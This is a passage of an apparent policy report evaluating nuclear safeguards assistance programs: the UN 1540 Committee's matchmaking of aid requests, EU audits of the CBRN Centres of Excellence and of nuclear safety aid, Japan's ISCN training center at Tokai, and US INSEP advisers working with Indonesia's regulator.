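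Resolution 2663, adopted in November 2022, extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. It instructed the committee to maintain a comprehensive, current list of assistance providers, review how well the matching works, and hold open briefings where donors can present their offers. In November 2024 the committee approved revised procedures and new templates. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), the aim was to share requests, process responses and deliver assistance faster. The new request template went online in January 2025.

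Stimson's database is another remedy, because a state can use it to look for help without waiting for a reply. The current version is the *1540 Assistance Support Initiative Database*, hosted by the Global Partnership, a group of donor governments that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Users can search past and present programs by region, type of support and risk, and donors can check whether someone else has already done the work.

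Comparing the committee's 2016 figures with those in its 2025 briefings gives little sign that matching has improved:

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States offering help | 47 | 46 |
| Organizations offering help | 16 | 20 |
| Offering states that had responded to a request | 9 | Not given |
| Offering organizations that had responded | 8 | Not given |
| Requests met as asked | "Very few examples" | Not given |
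| Voluntary national action plans submitted, including updates | 24 | 48 |

States have also made few requests for which the new templates could be used. They made one matchmaking request in 2022 and four in 2023, according to the 1540 Committee, and four in 2024. The committee received five requests of all kinds in 2025 up to mid-November. Some were probably for help with paperwork, because the chair had reported in August that none so far that year needed matchmaking. The committee's *What's New?* page shows that it published requests from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala during 2025. Guatemala had been in the COMPASS pilot, which suggests that even tailored help on safeguards does not cover all of a state's duties under the resolution. In 2024 the committee wrote to all member states and 39 organizations, inviting them to update their offers of help. Two states and one organization had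 done so by the following August.

The number of action plans did double. These plans are voluntary, and states often write them with help from the committee's experts or a regional organization. In Costa Rica, for example, the Organization of American States led a first workshop in August 2025, and Germany paid for a second in April 2026. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended the second, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Writing a plan makes ministries agree on what they lack, which should lead to requests a donor can answer, but it does not itself account for any uranium.

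### Preparing for the 2027 review

The committee must finish its next comprehensive review by December 2027. In December 2025 it agreed on how to conduct the review. It has begun updating the national matrices and asked states to send new information for them by the end of May 2026. The committee agreed on its 2026 work program more easily than on the previous one. Britain, its long-standing vice-chair, wrote a single draft, and the members adopted it with minor changes. Under this program, the committee discusses the findings of its reports on assistance every six months.

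Money and staff are still short. Laura Navalta, who works on the committee's business at the British mission to the UN, told UNODA that UN staff cuts and vacancies among the experts had lengthened translation times, and that the program allows for this. In February 2026, the Organization of American States brought aid providers together in Washington to map pending requests from Latin America and the Caribbean, which might at least stop two donors from answering the same request. At a meeting in March, UN bodies and regional coordinators discussed sharing costs because funding had become tighter and more competitive.

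UNODA is itself looking for donors. It presented two proposals to the Global Partnership in November 2025 and a third in February 2026, for training in small island states, and was still inviting funding for all three in June. A dedicated fund like the one the committee suggested ten years earlier could have paid for at least some of the proposed work.

The updated matrices will show which laws and controls states have adopted since the last review, but not whether a donor's help contributed to them. To find that out, the committee would need to record when each request arrived, who replied and when, what they delivered, and whether the state got what it had asked for. The six-monthly discussions would be an obvious place to collect this information, if states and donors send it.

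## Organizing aid through regional centers: the EU program and its auditors

A government that asks for help through the 1540 Committee must work out what it needs largely on its own. The European Union's Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Centres of Excellence program puts more effort into the steps before a request. Officials from several ministries first list what their country lacks, then compare needs with neighboring countries and propose projects that the EU may fund.

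The program began in May 2010, with budgets of about €239 million for 2009 to 2020. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined it in 2014 and again in *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018). There is little independent evidence on COMPASS, so an outside audit of a comparable program is worth studying closely.

### How the centers work

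A Centre of Excellence is a network of countries in one region, served by a small secretariat, and not a laboratory or school as the name might suggest. The eight regions have secretariats in countries such as Georgia, Jordan, Kenya and the Philippines.

Each government appoints a national focal point, an official who speaks for the country in the program and assembles a national team. The team may include customs, police, the health and environment ministries, universities and the nuclear regulator. Trapp (2017), in *The EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence Initiative After Six Years*, notes that each country decides who belongs. For nuclear accounting, such a team could connect the customs officer who clears a uranium shipment with the regulator who has to record it.

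The team then fills in a needs assessment questionnaire of about 300 questions on topics such as the country's laws and institutions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, designed the questionnaire and sends experts to help the team answer it. The country is still assessing itself, whereas in an ISSAS mission outsiders examine the system. The gaps the questionnaire reveals go into a national action plan. Georgia wrote one of the first plans, for 2015 to 2019, without using the questionnaire. It had 30 priorities and 118 specific measures.

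Focal points meet at regional round tables, generally twice a year, to discuss project proposals. The Commission chooses which to fund and hires an organization to carry them out. Most projects have offered training, and some have also supplied equipment, arranged study visits or helped revise laws.

The EU adopted this bottom-up design partly to make the results last. Trapp, who served on four teams that evaluated the program, says many donors at the time believed that one-way aid did not produce lasting results. They expected a country that chose its own project to be more committed to it and more likely to keep it going. The two audits allow a rough test of that idea.

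### The small share for nuclear accounting

Nuclear accounting is a small part of the program. The Court's list of projects up to October 2017 has 66 entries, seven of which deal only with radiological and nuclear material. Their budgets add up to about €9.7 million, 9 percent of the list's total. Most of the seven concern nuclear security, export controls, detection or forensics, and none has nuclear material accounting in its title. Some of the broader projects may have touched on accounting.

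Project 60 came closest. It had a budget of €3.5 million and was originally scheduled to run in Eastern and Central Africa from November 2016 to November 2019. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which carried it out, listed help with IAEA safeguards obligations as part of the project's purpose. In practice, the accounting work mainly covered radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and factories, which sometimes end up with no owner. The project aimed to improve control of these sources and to create or upgrade audited national inventories of them.

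According to the EU CBRN Centres of Excellence's *Project 060*, 364 national experts improved their skills, 43 people trained as instructors, and all 11 countries received a new tool for RAIS, the IAEA software that regulators use to register radiation sources. These figures do not show whether the registers are now complete. Most radioactive sources fall outside safeguards, so a country could register every cobalt source in its hospitals and still need to give the IAEA an inventory of its uranium. But the skills carry over because both jobs require keeping a register up to date.

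Project 60 may not have come out of the bottom-up process. The Court marked it as a proposal from the region, but the program's own page describes it as part of an earlier EU activity that did not start with a proposal from the centers.

Project 29 used about €620,000 from the EU to help students from Southeast Asia attend a master's program at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. The program covered nuclear safety, security and safeguards. The EU Global Threats programme, which now includes the centers, lists the project as running from December 2012 to March 2016. Teaching began in November 2013, according to *Research Projects at Chulalongkorn University for the Master Degree program* (2014). NSSPI, a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, reported that the Joint Research Centre held a week-long safeguards course with Chulalongkorn in October 2014.

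In January 2017, ten months after the EU project ended, Chulalongkorn University (2017) still listed nuclear security and safeguards as a field of graduate study. This is a modest sign of durability, because a prospectus can list a subject that few students take.

The EU also pays for safeguards training from a separate nuclear safety budget. One such contract, described in the European Commission's *Provision of education and training in Nuclear Safeguards*, gave €700,000 to a French institute in 2019. The institute held eight sessions for 88 people from 23 countries, at about €8,000 per person. Trainees worked in groups on a state accounting system for an imaginary facility, which is much closer to SSAC work than most of what the centers do. More than 80 percent of them came from regulators or ministries. They scored above 16 out of 20 in tests at the end of each session, which is good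 evidence of what they had learned by then but no evidence of what they did once they got home.

### How the Court checked the program in 2018

The auditors worked from February to October 2017. They read project files, interviewed Commission officials and went to Georgia in June and to Jordan and Lebanon in September, where they spoke to 15 project recipients and three contractors. They also sent questionnaires to all eight secretariats and to samples of focal points, EU delegations (the EU's embassies), contractors and contact points. Of the 61 they approached, 41 replied, including 11 of 18 focal points.

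The design is reasonable for an audit of management but limited as a study of results. The auditors visited nobody in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, where more than half of the partner countries are. Focal points who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer the survey. Both problems matter most for the Court's favorable findings about national teams, because the figures on paperwork and delays come from program records.

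By October 2017, 26 of the 58 partner countries had finished the questionnaire. Only 18 had an action plan, and four of those had written theirs without using the questionnaire method. None of the countries in Central Asia, the Gulf, or North Africa and the Sahel had finished a plan, while six of the ten in Southeast Asia had.

Some governments were unstable or not very interested, but the Commission was also slow. Countries waited 19 months on average for a workshop on their questionnaire or action plan. The Joint Research Centre cut its work on the program from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017, even though more countries were joining. Projects then took more than 18 months on average to go from proposal to start. A country that needed separate workshops for the questionnaire and the plan before proposing a project could therefore expect to wait more than four and a half years for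 the project to begin. Countries could propose projects without a plan, and many did, so what the EU funded often had little to do with the needs assessment.

Another weakness, which more staff would not have fixed, was that the questionnaire showed what a country lacked but gave too little guidance on which gaps were dangerous. If a country had no written rules for a few grams of uranium in a university and no lock on a store of toxic chemicals, the team could not tell from the answers alone which to deal with first. The Commission did not rank proposals by risk either; the Court found that it took them on a first-come, first-served basis.

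### What continued after the projects ended

The Court named the national teams and the start of regional cooperation as two major successes. By October 2017, 57 of the 58 countries had a focal point. The Court counted 46 national teams, although its regional figures add up to 44. Either way, about three-quarters of the countries had a team.

Training did much worse. Only "a handful of training activities" had continued after their projects ended, even though some were courses for future trainers, which donors use so that teaching can continue without them. The vast majority of the projects the Court examined had no arrangements to sustain their results, and most were stand-alone, with no longer-term plan. National budgets were small because CBRN was not a top priority, and some activities were too advanced for countries that lacked basic equipment.

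It makes sense that a team would outlast a course. Its members already have government jobs, so a meeting requires little more than their time. A course needs a teacher, a budget and new students every year, and when the contract ends, it may be nobody's job to find them.

However, the comparison somewhat favors the teams, because they still had EU money and the courses had lost theirs. In a number of countries, EU-paid experts at the regional secretariats helped run the team's meetings, and the Court said this support could not last in the long term. Some teams also had a weak legal status or members who were too busy to attend, and focal points often lacked authority over other ministries. The audit shows that the teams existed after seven years of the program, which it could not show for most of the training. It does not establish how many teams would keep meeting without EU help.

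Georgia is the best example of what a working team can do. Its interagency council meets every year to discuss progress on the action plan and invites donors to attend. After a special donor meeting in November 2017, two EU member states offered help with medical emergencies and military training, and a large non-EU donor said that all its future CBRN aid would follow the plan. The plan gave donors something more specific to respond to than many requests to the 1540 Committee did.

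The Commission collected limited evidence on durability. Independent experts had completed on-the-spot monitoring reports for only six of 60 projects. The Joint Research Centre was responsible for evaluating all 60, but it worked from documents alone, and a third of the evaluations remained incomplete because documents were missing. Final evaluations came an average of 19 months after the final project report. The Court did not report how many courses continued or stopped, so its finding on durability is a judgment based on files and interviews.

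Poor records also wasted money. Contractors could not easily find what earlier projects had produced, and several duplicated existing introductory courses.

### What the Commission answered

The Court prints the Commission's replies with its report. The Commission accepted all six recommendations but disputed some of the findings behind them.

| Criticism | Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Money did not go mainly to the regions that posed the most direct risk to the EU | Disagreed: diseases such as Ebola come from further away, and a voluntary program cannot force projects on countries |
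| First-come, first-served selection | This gave priority to the most mature proposals and the most active regions |
| 19-month wait for workshops | Staff cuts; the queue showed that countries wanted the help, and 2018 and 2019 would have more resources |
| No proper risk assessment in the questionnaire | Would add one |
| No clear objectives or measures of results | Agreed; was working on indicators |
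| Few arrangements to keep results going | Hoped that more involvement by EU delegations would help |

The Commission has a point about disease, since an outbreak in West Africa can reach Europe. Its defense of the selection method is weaker, because a region that can write a good proposal quickly probably already has some capable officials. The method may therefore favor the countries that need help least.

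The one-sentence reply on durability doesn't address the problem. An EU ambassador can keep raising the subject with a minister, which may help a national team, but that won't provide money for a trainer's salary. The Court had not asked for much more, however. None of its six recommendations would have required each project to specify who would take over its work and how they would pay for it. The closest was to look for other sources of funding.

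The Commission also reported that in March 2018 the network's focal point in Burkina Faso learned of a theft of radioactive material and immediately told his counterpart in Mali, so that they could discuss what to do at the border. This is a single case, reported by the organization that runs the program, but it shows why knowing each other before material goes missing can help officials.

### From the first audit to 63 countries

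The first audit had a narrower scope. The European Court of Auditors (2014) examined whether the program could work as the EU had set it up, and concluded that it could once the Commission had finished several parts of it. The Court also recorded that a monitoring system was in place. Four years later it called the monitoring inadequate; flaws in such a system can go unnoticed until someone looks for a project's results in it.

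In 2018 the Court judged that the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had fully carried out three of its six earlier recommendations by sending technical experts to the secretariats, involving partner countries more in projects and improving cooperation among the EU bodies concerned. They had partly carried out two others, on speeding up projects and giving EU delegations a larger role. They had not carried out the sixth, which was to concentrate the money on the areas most relevant to EU security.

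The Court had recommended involving partner countries, expecting this to increase their commitment and ensure that results lasted. Countries did become more involved. From project 33 onward, the regions proposed 20 projects and the Commission proposed nine. Yet the same report found that the vast majority of projects it examined had no provision for continuing. Choosing a project evidently does not commit a government to pay for it later. This evidence is incomplete, because many of the projects that countries had proposed were still running in 2017.

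Progress on the plans was also slower than EU governments wanted. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 17/2014* (October 2015) encouraged the Commission to promote questionnaires and action plans in every partner country. Two years later, fewer than half of those countries had finished their questionnaires, and fewer than a third had finished their action plans.

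Meanwhile the program kept growing, from 43 partner countries at the first audit to 58 in October 2017, 61 by 2019 (Cazaubon, *7th International Meeting of National Focal Points*), and 63 by May 2025, according to the EU Global Threats programme (2025) in its announcement of a booklet for the centers' 15th anniversary. The average yearly budget fell from about €22 million in 2009–2013 to €19 million in 2014–2020. Using the number of partners at each audit, funding per country fell from roughly €500,000 to €330,000 a year. The Commission argued that dangerous materials cross borders, so a region with gaps in its membership is less useful. This is true for smuggling, but a national accounting system has to work inside each country, and less money per country makes that harder.

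The program has since added some of what the Court asked for. The EU Global Threats programme's *EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence* now lists risk assessments alongside needs assessments, and the recent Project 106 offers tabletop and field exercises that build on earlier training. The program's current overview gives the number of partner countries but not how many have finished a questionnaire or a plan, which would measure progress better.

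The EU also still pays for on-site experts at the regional secretariats, under project 94. The Court considered this support unsustainable, and most national teams have probably yet to manage without it. UNICRI, which helps coordinate the network, has been trying to bring in other donors because the EU cannot meet every need alone, according to The European, a security magazine. The program's subject matter has also widened, although the Court warned in 2018 against adding new themes while so much of the original work remained. ISTC is running project 101, which will use satellites, digital models and AI to help 19 countries protect critical infrastructure.

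### The audit of nuclear safety aid

The European Court of Auditors has now also audited the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation, the separate budget that paid for the French safeguards course. The instrument received about €300 million for each of the periods 2014–2020 and 2021–2027. The Court adopted its report, *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026), on January 27, 2026.

The auditors sampled 14 of the 173 contracts that the instrument financed between 2014 and 2024, drawn from Armenia, Central Asia, Iran and Ukraine. They chose the contracts partly for their size, so the sample does not represent small training contracts well. They visited Armenia and Uzbekistan and spoke to people in Ukraine by video because of the war.

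Safeguards are a minor part of the report. One of the instrument's three legal objectives is to help countries outside the EU establish effective safeguards, and the bodies that run a country's system of accounting for nuclear material can receive its aid. But the audit was about preventing accidents and radiation harm. The contracts in the sample were mainly for construction, clean-up, equipment and consultancy, and the Court did not assess whether any country's accounting had improved.

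The audit discusses safeguards aid only in the case of Iran. The EU had begun projects on nuclear safety and safeguards there under the 2015 nuclear deal. It launched new contracts worth €11.6 million in December 2021 and November 2023, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had stopped complying with parts of it. Travel restrictions and renewed sanctions then slowed the work considerably. The Court concluded that the projects were motivated more by geopolitics than by the size of the safety risk. That choice may have been defensible, since the EU was trying to preserve the deal, but a project that depends on a political agreement can stall when the agreement fails, even if it is well run.

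None of the agreements the European Court of Auditors examined set a minimum period for which recipients had to use and maintain what the EU had paid for. One contract for a water monitoring system in Central Asia expired in 2022 with no system installed. In Armenia, which the EU had supported since the 1990s, both the regulator and the nuclear power plant still lacked staff or expertise. The Court did praise one equipment contract that included a first set of spare parts and help with installation.

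Delivery was also slow, with only two of the 14 contracts producing their outputs within the original time frame. Of the seven that had finished or nearly finished, five delivered everything planned, one delivered most of it and one delivered none of the key items. Nine of the 14 used a formal table of objectives and indicators, but in seven of those nine the indicators covered only what the contractor delivered, not what changed as a result. Much the same complaint was made in 2018 about a different program under the same Commission department, which then had a different name.

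This time the Court's recommendations dealt with durability more directly. It asked the Commission to consider, by the end of 2027, how likely results are to last when it chooses projects, and to check, by the end of 2028, whether recipients are still using what it paid for, with visits where necessary. For a safeguards course, this could mean calling the 88 trainees two years later to ask whether they still work on safeguards and whether their countries now report on time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2025) had already set out a successor to the instrument for 2028 to 2034, and EU governments could still change the text when the Court published its findings.

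## Training officials: Japan's center at Tokai

In the EU program, only a handful of training activities continued after their projects ended. Japan instead funds a permanent school, the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security (ISCN), in the village of Tokai northeast of Tokyo. It has taught officials from Asia and elsewhere since 2011, and its courses will continue as long as Japan keeps funding them. There is little public evidence on whether officials use the training at home.

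### From a summit pledge to a school

In April 2010 the United States hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit, where governments discussed how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Japan promised to open a center to help Asian countries, and that December it opened one inside the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the national nuclear research institute. Naoi, Robertson and Noro (2016), in *The Capacity-Building Support Activities of the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation*, point out that JAEA had experience with every step of the fuel cycle. JAEA staff were already visiting Southeast Asian governments in 2010 to ask what training they needed.

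Most of the teaching is about security, because that was the subject of the pledge. Security courses cover fences, sensors, insider threats and cyberattacks, and safeguards courses cover accounting and reporting. ISCN has also held a few seminars on treaties and international rules, mainly to find out what help a particular country wanted.

ISCN offers safeguards courses for IAEA inspectors as well as for people who run national systems. JAEA's *Instructor Training Program*, a web page that also describes ISCN's other courses, lists the inspector courses along with training in radiation measurement and in the declarations that an additional protocol requires. One of the inspector courses, on plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, was the only comprehensive course on its subject, according to IAEA comments in JAEA's *核不拡散・核セキュリティ分野の人材育成に関わる5年間の総括と今後について* (2015), a review of the center's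 first five years. ISCN hosted two safeguards courses for Iran, in 2017 and 2018, to support the nuclear deal. In 2021 it developed and ran an online course with the IAEA for states with small quantities protocols, according to JAEA's *第3期中長期計画期間の成果と今後に向けて* (2022).

### Two weeks on national accounting

ISCN's main safeguards course lasts two weeks and covers national accounting systems (SSACs). It began in 1996, before the center existed, and ISCN took it over in 2011. By the end of 2014, 317 people from 51 countries had completed it, in classes of up to 28. Indonesia had sent the most, with 27, followed by Japan with 24 and Vietnam with 21. Although JAEA calls it a regional course, Ukraine had sent 16 people and Armenia 10. Regulators are the main audience for ISCN's safeguards and security training, according to *JAEA/ISCN Activity Report* (Inoue, 2025).

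The safeguards courses cover the IAEA's system and the methods of nuclear material accounting. Trainees then practice at JAEA's own nuclear facilities, and staff who do this work there give lectures. Trainees can also work in a virtual plant, which JAEA adapted for safeguards exercises between 2015 and 2022. Security trainees have fewer chances to learn in a real plant because its defenses are confidential, so they use a mock site with real fences, cameras and an alarm station.

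JAEA's *人材育成支援事業の取組みと今後について* (2019), a plan for the center's training, included two instruments for teaching officials to measure plutonium without opening its container. A germanium detector measures gamma rays to find the proportions of the plutonium isotopes. The other instrument counts neutrons that arrive almost together, as they do when a nucleus splits. Combining the two readings gives the amount of plutonium. A new course on measurement techniques started in fiscal 2022. Measurement skills matter mainly to countries that handle nuclear material in bulk.

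The SSAC course includes a visit to Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Naoi and his coauthors say such visits strengthen trainees' motivation to keep working in the field.

*Good practices in provision of nuclear safeguards and security training courses* (2017) describes how NNSA and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, helped ISCN find and prepare instructors for the SSAC course and a two-week course on physical protection.

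The physical protection course shows how such a handover can work. Sandia's experts first taught a pilot course for JAEA engineers, researchers and managers in August 2011. Two months later, JAEA staff lectured at the first regional course, with Sandia's experts there to help. By 2016 ISCN supplied most of the instructors and developed most of the curriculum, but a couple of instructors still came from Sandia each year, and new Japanese instructors attended Sandia's own course. JAEA still had American help after five years despite its decades of nuclear experience and steady budget, so a small regulator would probably need longer.

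The IAEA helps run SSAC training, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sends instructors. NNSA and ISCN attend each other's safeguards courses and share materials. ISCN began teaching the SSAC course online in 2020, during the pandemic. In-person regional training resumed in fiscal 2022, according to JAEA's *Development of Technology and Human Capacity Building*, and ISCN held a regional SSAC course in June 2025. Online teaching means a small office doesn't have to go two weeks without its accountant, but it can't fully replace handling the instruments.

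### How many people came, and for what

By March 2016, ISCN had held 100 courses for 2,748 participants, more than 60 percent of them from outside Japan. The totals rose to 105 courses and 2,901 participants that August, and to 238 courses and 6,008 participants by February 2024, according to JAEA's *令和5年度成果と令和6年度取組のハイライト* (2024). Inoue gives 264 courses and 6,940 participants from 117 countries by November 2025.

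These totals do not show how many people studied accounting. Japan's science ministry (MEXT) funds the center and evaluates it every five years, and its evaluations, *核不拡散・核セキュリティ関連業務の中間評価結果（案）* (2020) and *研究開発課題の中間評価結果（案）* (2026), do separate the subjects. The table covers Japanese fiscal years, from April 2015 to March 2025.

| | Fiscal 2015–2019 | Fiscal 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards courses | 24 | 17 |
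| Safeguards participants | 496 | 375 |
| Security courses | 78 | 58 |
| Security participants | 1,879 | 1,355 |
| All participants | 2,409 | 1,730 |
| Participants from outside Japan | Not given | 943 |

Over the ten years, 871 of the 4,139 participants, about a fifth, took a safeguards course. Both evaluations count people once for each course they attended, so the number of individuals is lower.

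In the second period, 340 of the 375 participants in safeguards courses came from outside Japan, compared with fewer than half of those in security courses. The safeguards courses averaged 68 foreign participants a year, some of whom may have been IAEA inspectors. So although the center has had nearly 7,000 participants in all, it probably trains only a few dozen foreign officials a year in safeguards.

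Inoue's more recent total also looks high. Adding MEXT's figures to the March 2016 total gives 257 courses and about 6,360 participants by March 2025. To reach Inoue's total, the center would have had to train nearly 600 participants in seven courses over the next eight months, but its courses have averaged about 23 participants each. His total may include larger seminars or have been counted differently.

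The budget has been steadier than attendance. MEXT set aside ¥288 million for training in fiscal 2015 and ¥270 million in fiscal 2025, according to MEXT's *核不拡散・核セキュリティに関する最近の取組について* (2025). From fiscal 2015 to 2019, the budget averaged about ¥590,000 per participant, or a little over $5,000 at the exchange rates of the time. That average includes both short domestic workshops and two-week international courses, so the SSAC course probably costs more per participant.

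### Regional courses, national courses or local instructors

A regional course lets ISCN help as many states as possible with limited resources. It suits subjects that are similar everywhere, such as filling in an inventory report, and officials get to know their counterparts in other countries. But each country gets few places. Indonesia sent 27 trainees to the SSAC course over 19 years, and Bangladesh had sent only seven people by 2014. If one of them moves to another ministry, their old office may lose much of what it gained from the training.

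Training also takes people away from their jobs. Naoi and his coauthors want training centers to coordinate their calendars so that governments can send people without being short-staffed at home. They recommend matching the length of a course to its participants. When ISCN adapted a five-day IAEA course on computer security for Japan, it cut the course to two days for plant operators and one for government officials, because most of them were too busy to attend for longer.

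A national course can use the country's own laws, forms and plants, and a whole office can attend together. In 2015, for example, ISCN and Sandia gave a five-day workshop for Türkiye's nuclear authority on how to review the security plans for its planned reactors. In its first five years ISCN also gave safeguards training to individual countries, including Vietnam, Malaysia, Jordan and Bangladesh. In 2024 JAEA also listed work on Bangladesh's SSAC through COMPASS. But the teachers' time goes to one country, so this format makes most sense when a country is about to take on new duties. In July 2025 ISCN said it would expand its bilateral help because countries' needs now differ so much. Some are preparing for nuclear power, while others mainly need laws for radioactive sources.

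Training local instructors comes closest to ISCN's stated goal of having Asian countries train their own people. A local instructor can teach in the national language and reach colleagues who will never get a place at Tokai. This works only if there are enough students, as in a country with several nuclear sites and regular recruitment. A state with one safeguards official and a deputy instead needs good notes and a place on a regional course.

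The country also has to decide which organization should host its training center. ISCN benefits from belonging to an organization that runs nuclear facilities, but it cannot make anyone in Japan attend. Naoi and his coauthors suggest that a center inside the regulator may work better where the priority is to reach every operator. That seems right for accounting, since one operator's bad records can make the national report inaccurate.

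Japan already had a program for training local instructors, though not in accounting. Since 1996, the Instructor Training Program has brought people to Tokai for three to five weeks to learn to teach reactor engineering, emergency preparedness or environmental radiation monitoring. They then teach follow-up courses at home with help from a few Japanese experts. According to JAEA, more than 1,500 people have taken the program's courses in Japan or online, and more than 7,400 have attended follow-up courses in partner countries. Former trainees can therefore reach many more people, but these figures don't show whether the courses would survive without Japanese support.

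In April 2025 JAEA merged ISCN with the center that ran this program. The new organization is called the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation, Security and Human Resource Development, and it kept the initials ISCN. JAEA says the merger lets it offer training in safety, security and safeguards together. That could help a small regulator, where the same few people may handle all three. The merger could also bring the follow-up model to accounting, which would be the most useful result for SSACs.

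There is little sign of this so far. The training plans in JAEA's *令和７年度成果と令和８年度取組のハイライト* (2026) are mostly about security, such as help for Brunei with radioactive sources. They also include a two-week school on security and safeguards for holders of an IAEA fellowship, in Japan in July and August 2026.

### What former trainees kept and used

ISCN's five-year review in September 2015 still listed following up on former trainees as a future task. The center began this follow-up that fiscal year, using questionnaires and interviews. It contacts people about five years after an overseas training course, late enough to learn whether they are still in the field. Naoi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016) studied the effects of the courses in *Providing Effective Human Capacity Programs for Asian Countries*, using an early survey of Asian participants and interviews in selected countries.

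MEXT's 2026 evaluation reports that former trainees had used ISCN's materials to train colleagues and had written or revised guidelines, and that ISCN had invited some of them back as instructors. But it doesn't report how many people replied, how many still worked in the field or which countries changed their guidelines. It also doesn't separate safeguards from security, so the examples could all be about physical protection. The ministry's committee, made up mainly of academics and industry representatives, nevertheless rated the training highly effective.

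Its only figures on the effect of the training come from satisfaction surveys. Each year, between 97 and 100 percent of participants said their course was worthwhile, against a target of 90 percent. Scores this high cannot show which courses work best, let alone whether anyone's inventory reports improved. The previous evaluation used even weaker evidence, citing thanks from Asian energy ministers and praise from NNSA as its measure of outcomes.

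ISCN staff also join IAEA missions, as they did in Brunei, Vietnam and Cambodia in 2023, and use them to keep track of former trainees and find out who stayed in post. JAEA's report on these visits does not include the number of people they found. Naoi, Robertson and Noro say that "many" former trainees have gone on to teach, but they don't give a number either.

Indonesia is the best example of a recipient taking over some of the teaching. Its nuclear regulator and its atomic energy agency both sent visiting researchers to ISCN to learn how to develop and teach security courses. The three organizations then arranged a five-day course on physical protection in Indonesia for September 2016, with former visiting researchers as lecturers. But JAEA's 2019 plan still listed physical protection courses with Indonesia for later years, so the country had probably not taken over completely. These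 courses also concerned security rather than safeguards, and MEXT's evaluation includes no example of a country that now runs its own SSAC course.

The training is even harder to link to a government's decisions. Vietnam concluded its additional protocol in September 2012, and ISCN ran workshops there on the declarations the protocol requires. The workshops may have made it easier to comply, but governments join such agreements for many reasons.

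There is better evidence that others use ISCN's teaching materials. Under an additional protocol, IAEA inspectors can visit a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some cases. ISCN made training videos about these visits. The IAEA shared them with member states through its website and used them in its own training, and Japan's regulator uses them to teach its staff. The videos remain available after trained officials leave, but their use does not show that inspections now go more smoothly.

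JAEA's 2019 plan said most training needs in the region had changed little since ISCN opened. Asian countries still had limited capacity to train their own people in safeguards and security, mainly because few of them had any experience with nuclear power. Training needs can persist even when courses work, because officials move on and new nuclear projects create new needs. This suggests that a donor should expect to pay for training for a long time. JAEA also said it had to keep developing its own instructors.

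ISCN could make its record much easier to judge by publishing the results of its five-year surveys, with separate figures for safeguards and security. The most useful figures would be how many people it contacted, how many replied, how many still worked on safeguards and how many had taught someone else. It has surveyed former trainees since fiscal 2015, so it may already have most of this data.

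## Advising a national authority over many years: the US safeguards engagement program

The US agency NNSA runs the International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP), which sends American specialists back to the same national authorities for years. By contrast, an official who finishes a two-week course at Tokai may go home to an office where nobody else knows how to do the work. Durbin calls INSEP "much more than a training program" in *Innovations in DOE/NNSA's International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*. Public records describe the advisers' work in some detail but contain much less about what their partners can now do without them.

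### How the advisers work

According to GAO, the program promotes the implementation of safeguards agreements, helps countries meet their duties to the IAEA, and gives them technology that makes the work easier. NNSA's *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*, an undated brochure, gives examples of what partners ask for. One country may need a system for sending the IAEA complete information on time, while another needs help explaining to ministers and universities why they have to report. NNSA works with the national authority to decide what the help will cover, and consults the IAEA.

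Many of the advisers come from the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Laboratory staff are especially useful for measurement problems. At the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, for example, INSEP staff, the plant's operators and the IAEA together measured holdup, the material left in pipes and equipment. Oak Ridge also hosts courses where foreign officials try out safeguards instruments and learn what to expect from an IAEA inspection.

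The American laboratory experts who advise partner countries may never have had to run a national system under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state and does not have the same safeguards duties as its partners. The IAEA's involvement partly makes up for this inexperience. Purvis (2014), the program's director at the time, reported in the presentation *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP) Overview* that IAEA experts review INSEP's training materials. The IAEA and NNSA also hold joint events, and an IAEA official told GAO that they meet every quarter to avoid duplicating each other's work.

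### Indonesia from 2004 to 2025

Indonesia became an INSEP partner in 2004, and ten years later Purvis called it the program's most active safeguards partner in Southeast Asia. When it joined, it already had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, concluded in 1980. The American advisers worked mainly with BAPETEN, the national nuclear regulator.

Indonesia's safeguards rules came early. Training slides from BRIN, the national research agency, list a 2005 BAPETEN regulation on nuclear material accounting and a 2011 one on the safeguards system. A separate 2006 regulation covers the additional protocol. Purvis lists regulatory development among INSEP and BAPETEN's joint work. INSEP usually reviews a country's own drafts, so Indonesian officials probably wrote most of the text. The public record does not show what the Americans changed.

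A regulator that requires an operator to measure its uranium also needs a way to check the result. BAPETEN therefore asked for help setting up its own safeguards laboratory. *Safeguards Implementation*, a conference paper by Oak Ridge and Los Alamos staff, describes the project. The advisers chose to strengthen one part of the national system at a time because they thought this more effective than working on all of it at once. They drafted a plan in August 2007, and the laboratory opened in February 2010.

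The laboratory let BAPETEN's staff identify and measure material independently of the operator, maintain their own instruments, and train inspectors on real equipment. The instruments were for nondestructive assay, which measures the radiation from an item without opening it or taking a sample. Some authorities cannot measure material independently and mostly just pass on the operators' figures.

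In July 2010 BAPETEN used the new equipment for practical exercises at a regional IAEA workshop in Jakarta. The two sides had also begun to discuss a second laboratory at BAPETEN's training center in Cisarua.

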